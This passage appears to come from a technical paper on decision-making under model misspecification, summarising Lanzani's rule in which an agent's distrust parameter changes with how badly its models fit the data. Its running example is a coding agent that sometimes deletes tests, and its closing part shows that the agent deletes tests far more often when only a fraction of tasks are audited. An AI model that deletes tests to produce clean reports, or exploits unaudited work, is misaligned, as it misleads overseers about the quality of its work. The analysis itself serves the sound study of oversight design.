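All these methods fix the degree of distrust in advance. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it change with experience. The agent has a list of models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, but it suspects that the list omits the truth. It values each option by the multiplier formula under every model on the list, then averages the results. After t observations it also computes a log-likelihood ratio, LLRₜ, which compares the best-fitting model on its list with the best fit from a much wider set. It then sets

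θₜ = c · t / LLRₜ,

where c is a positive constant. If the listed models explain the past well, LLRₜ stays small and θₜ grows, so the agent relaxes. If they keep failing, the average misfit settles at the KL divergence between the truth and the closest listed model, and θ settles at c divided by that number.

Lanzani asks for two guarantees. *Safety* means that the agent's long-run average payoff is at least about as good as what it could have secured against the worst outcomes. *Consistency* means that it has almost no regret when its models are almost right. Bayesian averaging isn't safe. In Lanzani's example, an agent can bet on heads or tails, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or stay out and get 0. The coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the agent's only models say 90 and 40 percent. The 40 percent model fits better, so a Bayesian ends up betting on tails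 forever and loses 0.2 per toss on average. With c below 0.2, an agent that follows Lanzani's rule becomes distrustful enough to stay out. Permanent max-min isn't consistent.

When the best-fitting model doesn't depend on what the agent does, Lanzani proves that his rule meets both conditions with a suitable c, and that rules in which distrust grows much faster or slower with misfit fail in some problems. The right c varies by problem, so designers still have to choose it.

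Lanzani predicts how an agent will act in the long run if its behavior settles down. If one of the agent's models is correct, the agent ends up maximizing expected utility under beliefs that match everything it sees. If none is correct, the result depends on how the agent treats the misfit between its models and the data. A lenient agent, which attributes too much of the misfit to chance, becomes an ordinary averaging agent that relies on its best-fitting models. A demanding agent, which treats early failures as conclusive, adopts max-min. An agent that follows the formula above ends up with multiplier preferences and a stable θ.

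But behavior may never settle. Suppose the coding agent's only model says that 10 percent of deletions are worth −50, and the real figure is 30 percent. While the agent makes honest fixes, its model predicts everything correctly and its distrust fades. Once θ passes about 177, it starts deleting tests, sees more failures than it forecast, and returns to honest fixes until later correct predictions dilute the record of failures. In the long run it deletes tests in a fraction c/27 of its tasks. With c = 2.7, it deletes tests in 10 percent of tasks and averages 1.9 per task, compared with 3 for always choosing C. With c = 0.27, it deletes them in 1 percent of tasks and averages 2.89. Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain why central banks have alternated between cautious and aggressive monetary policy.

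More distrust does not always correct a mistake. In one of Lanzani's examples, a buyer fails to realize that sellers ask more for better goods, and so bids too low. When the data don't fit her model, she becomes more cautious, and a bid of zero becomes more attractive because its result is certain.

Lanzani's agent sees the outcomes that determine its payoff. If a coding agent sees only test reports, its models correctly predict a clean report after every deletion, so its distrust fades even though the deletions do harm. Partial audits help only if the agent averages the misfit correctly. If reviewers audit one task in ten, an agent that counts every unaudited clean report as a success for its model will delete tests ten times as often as it would with full audits. If it averages only over audited tasks, the long-run share of deletions is again c/27.
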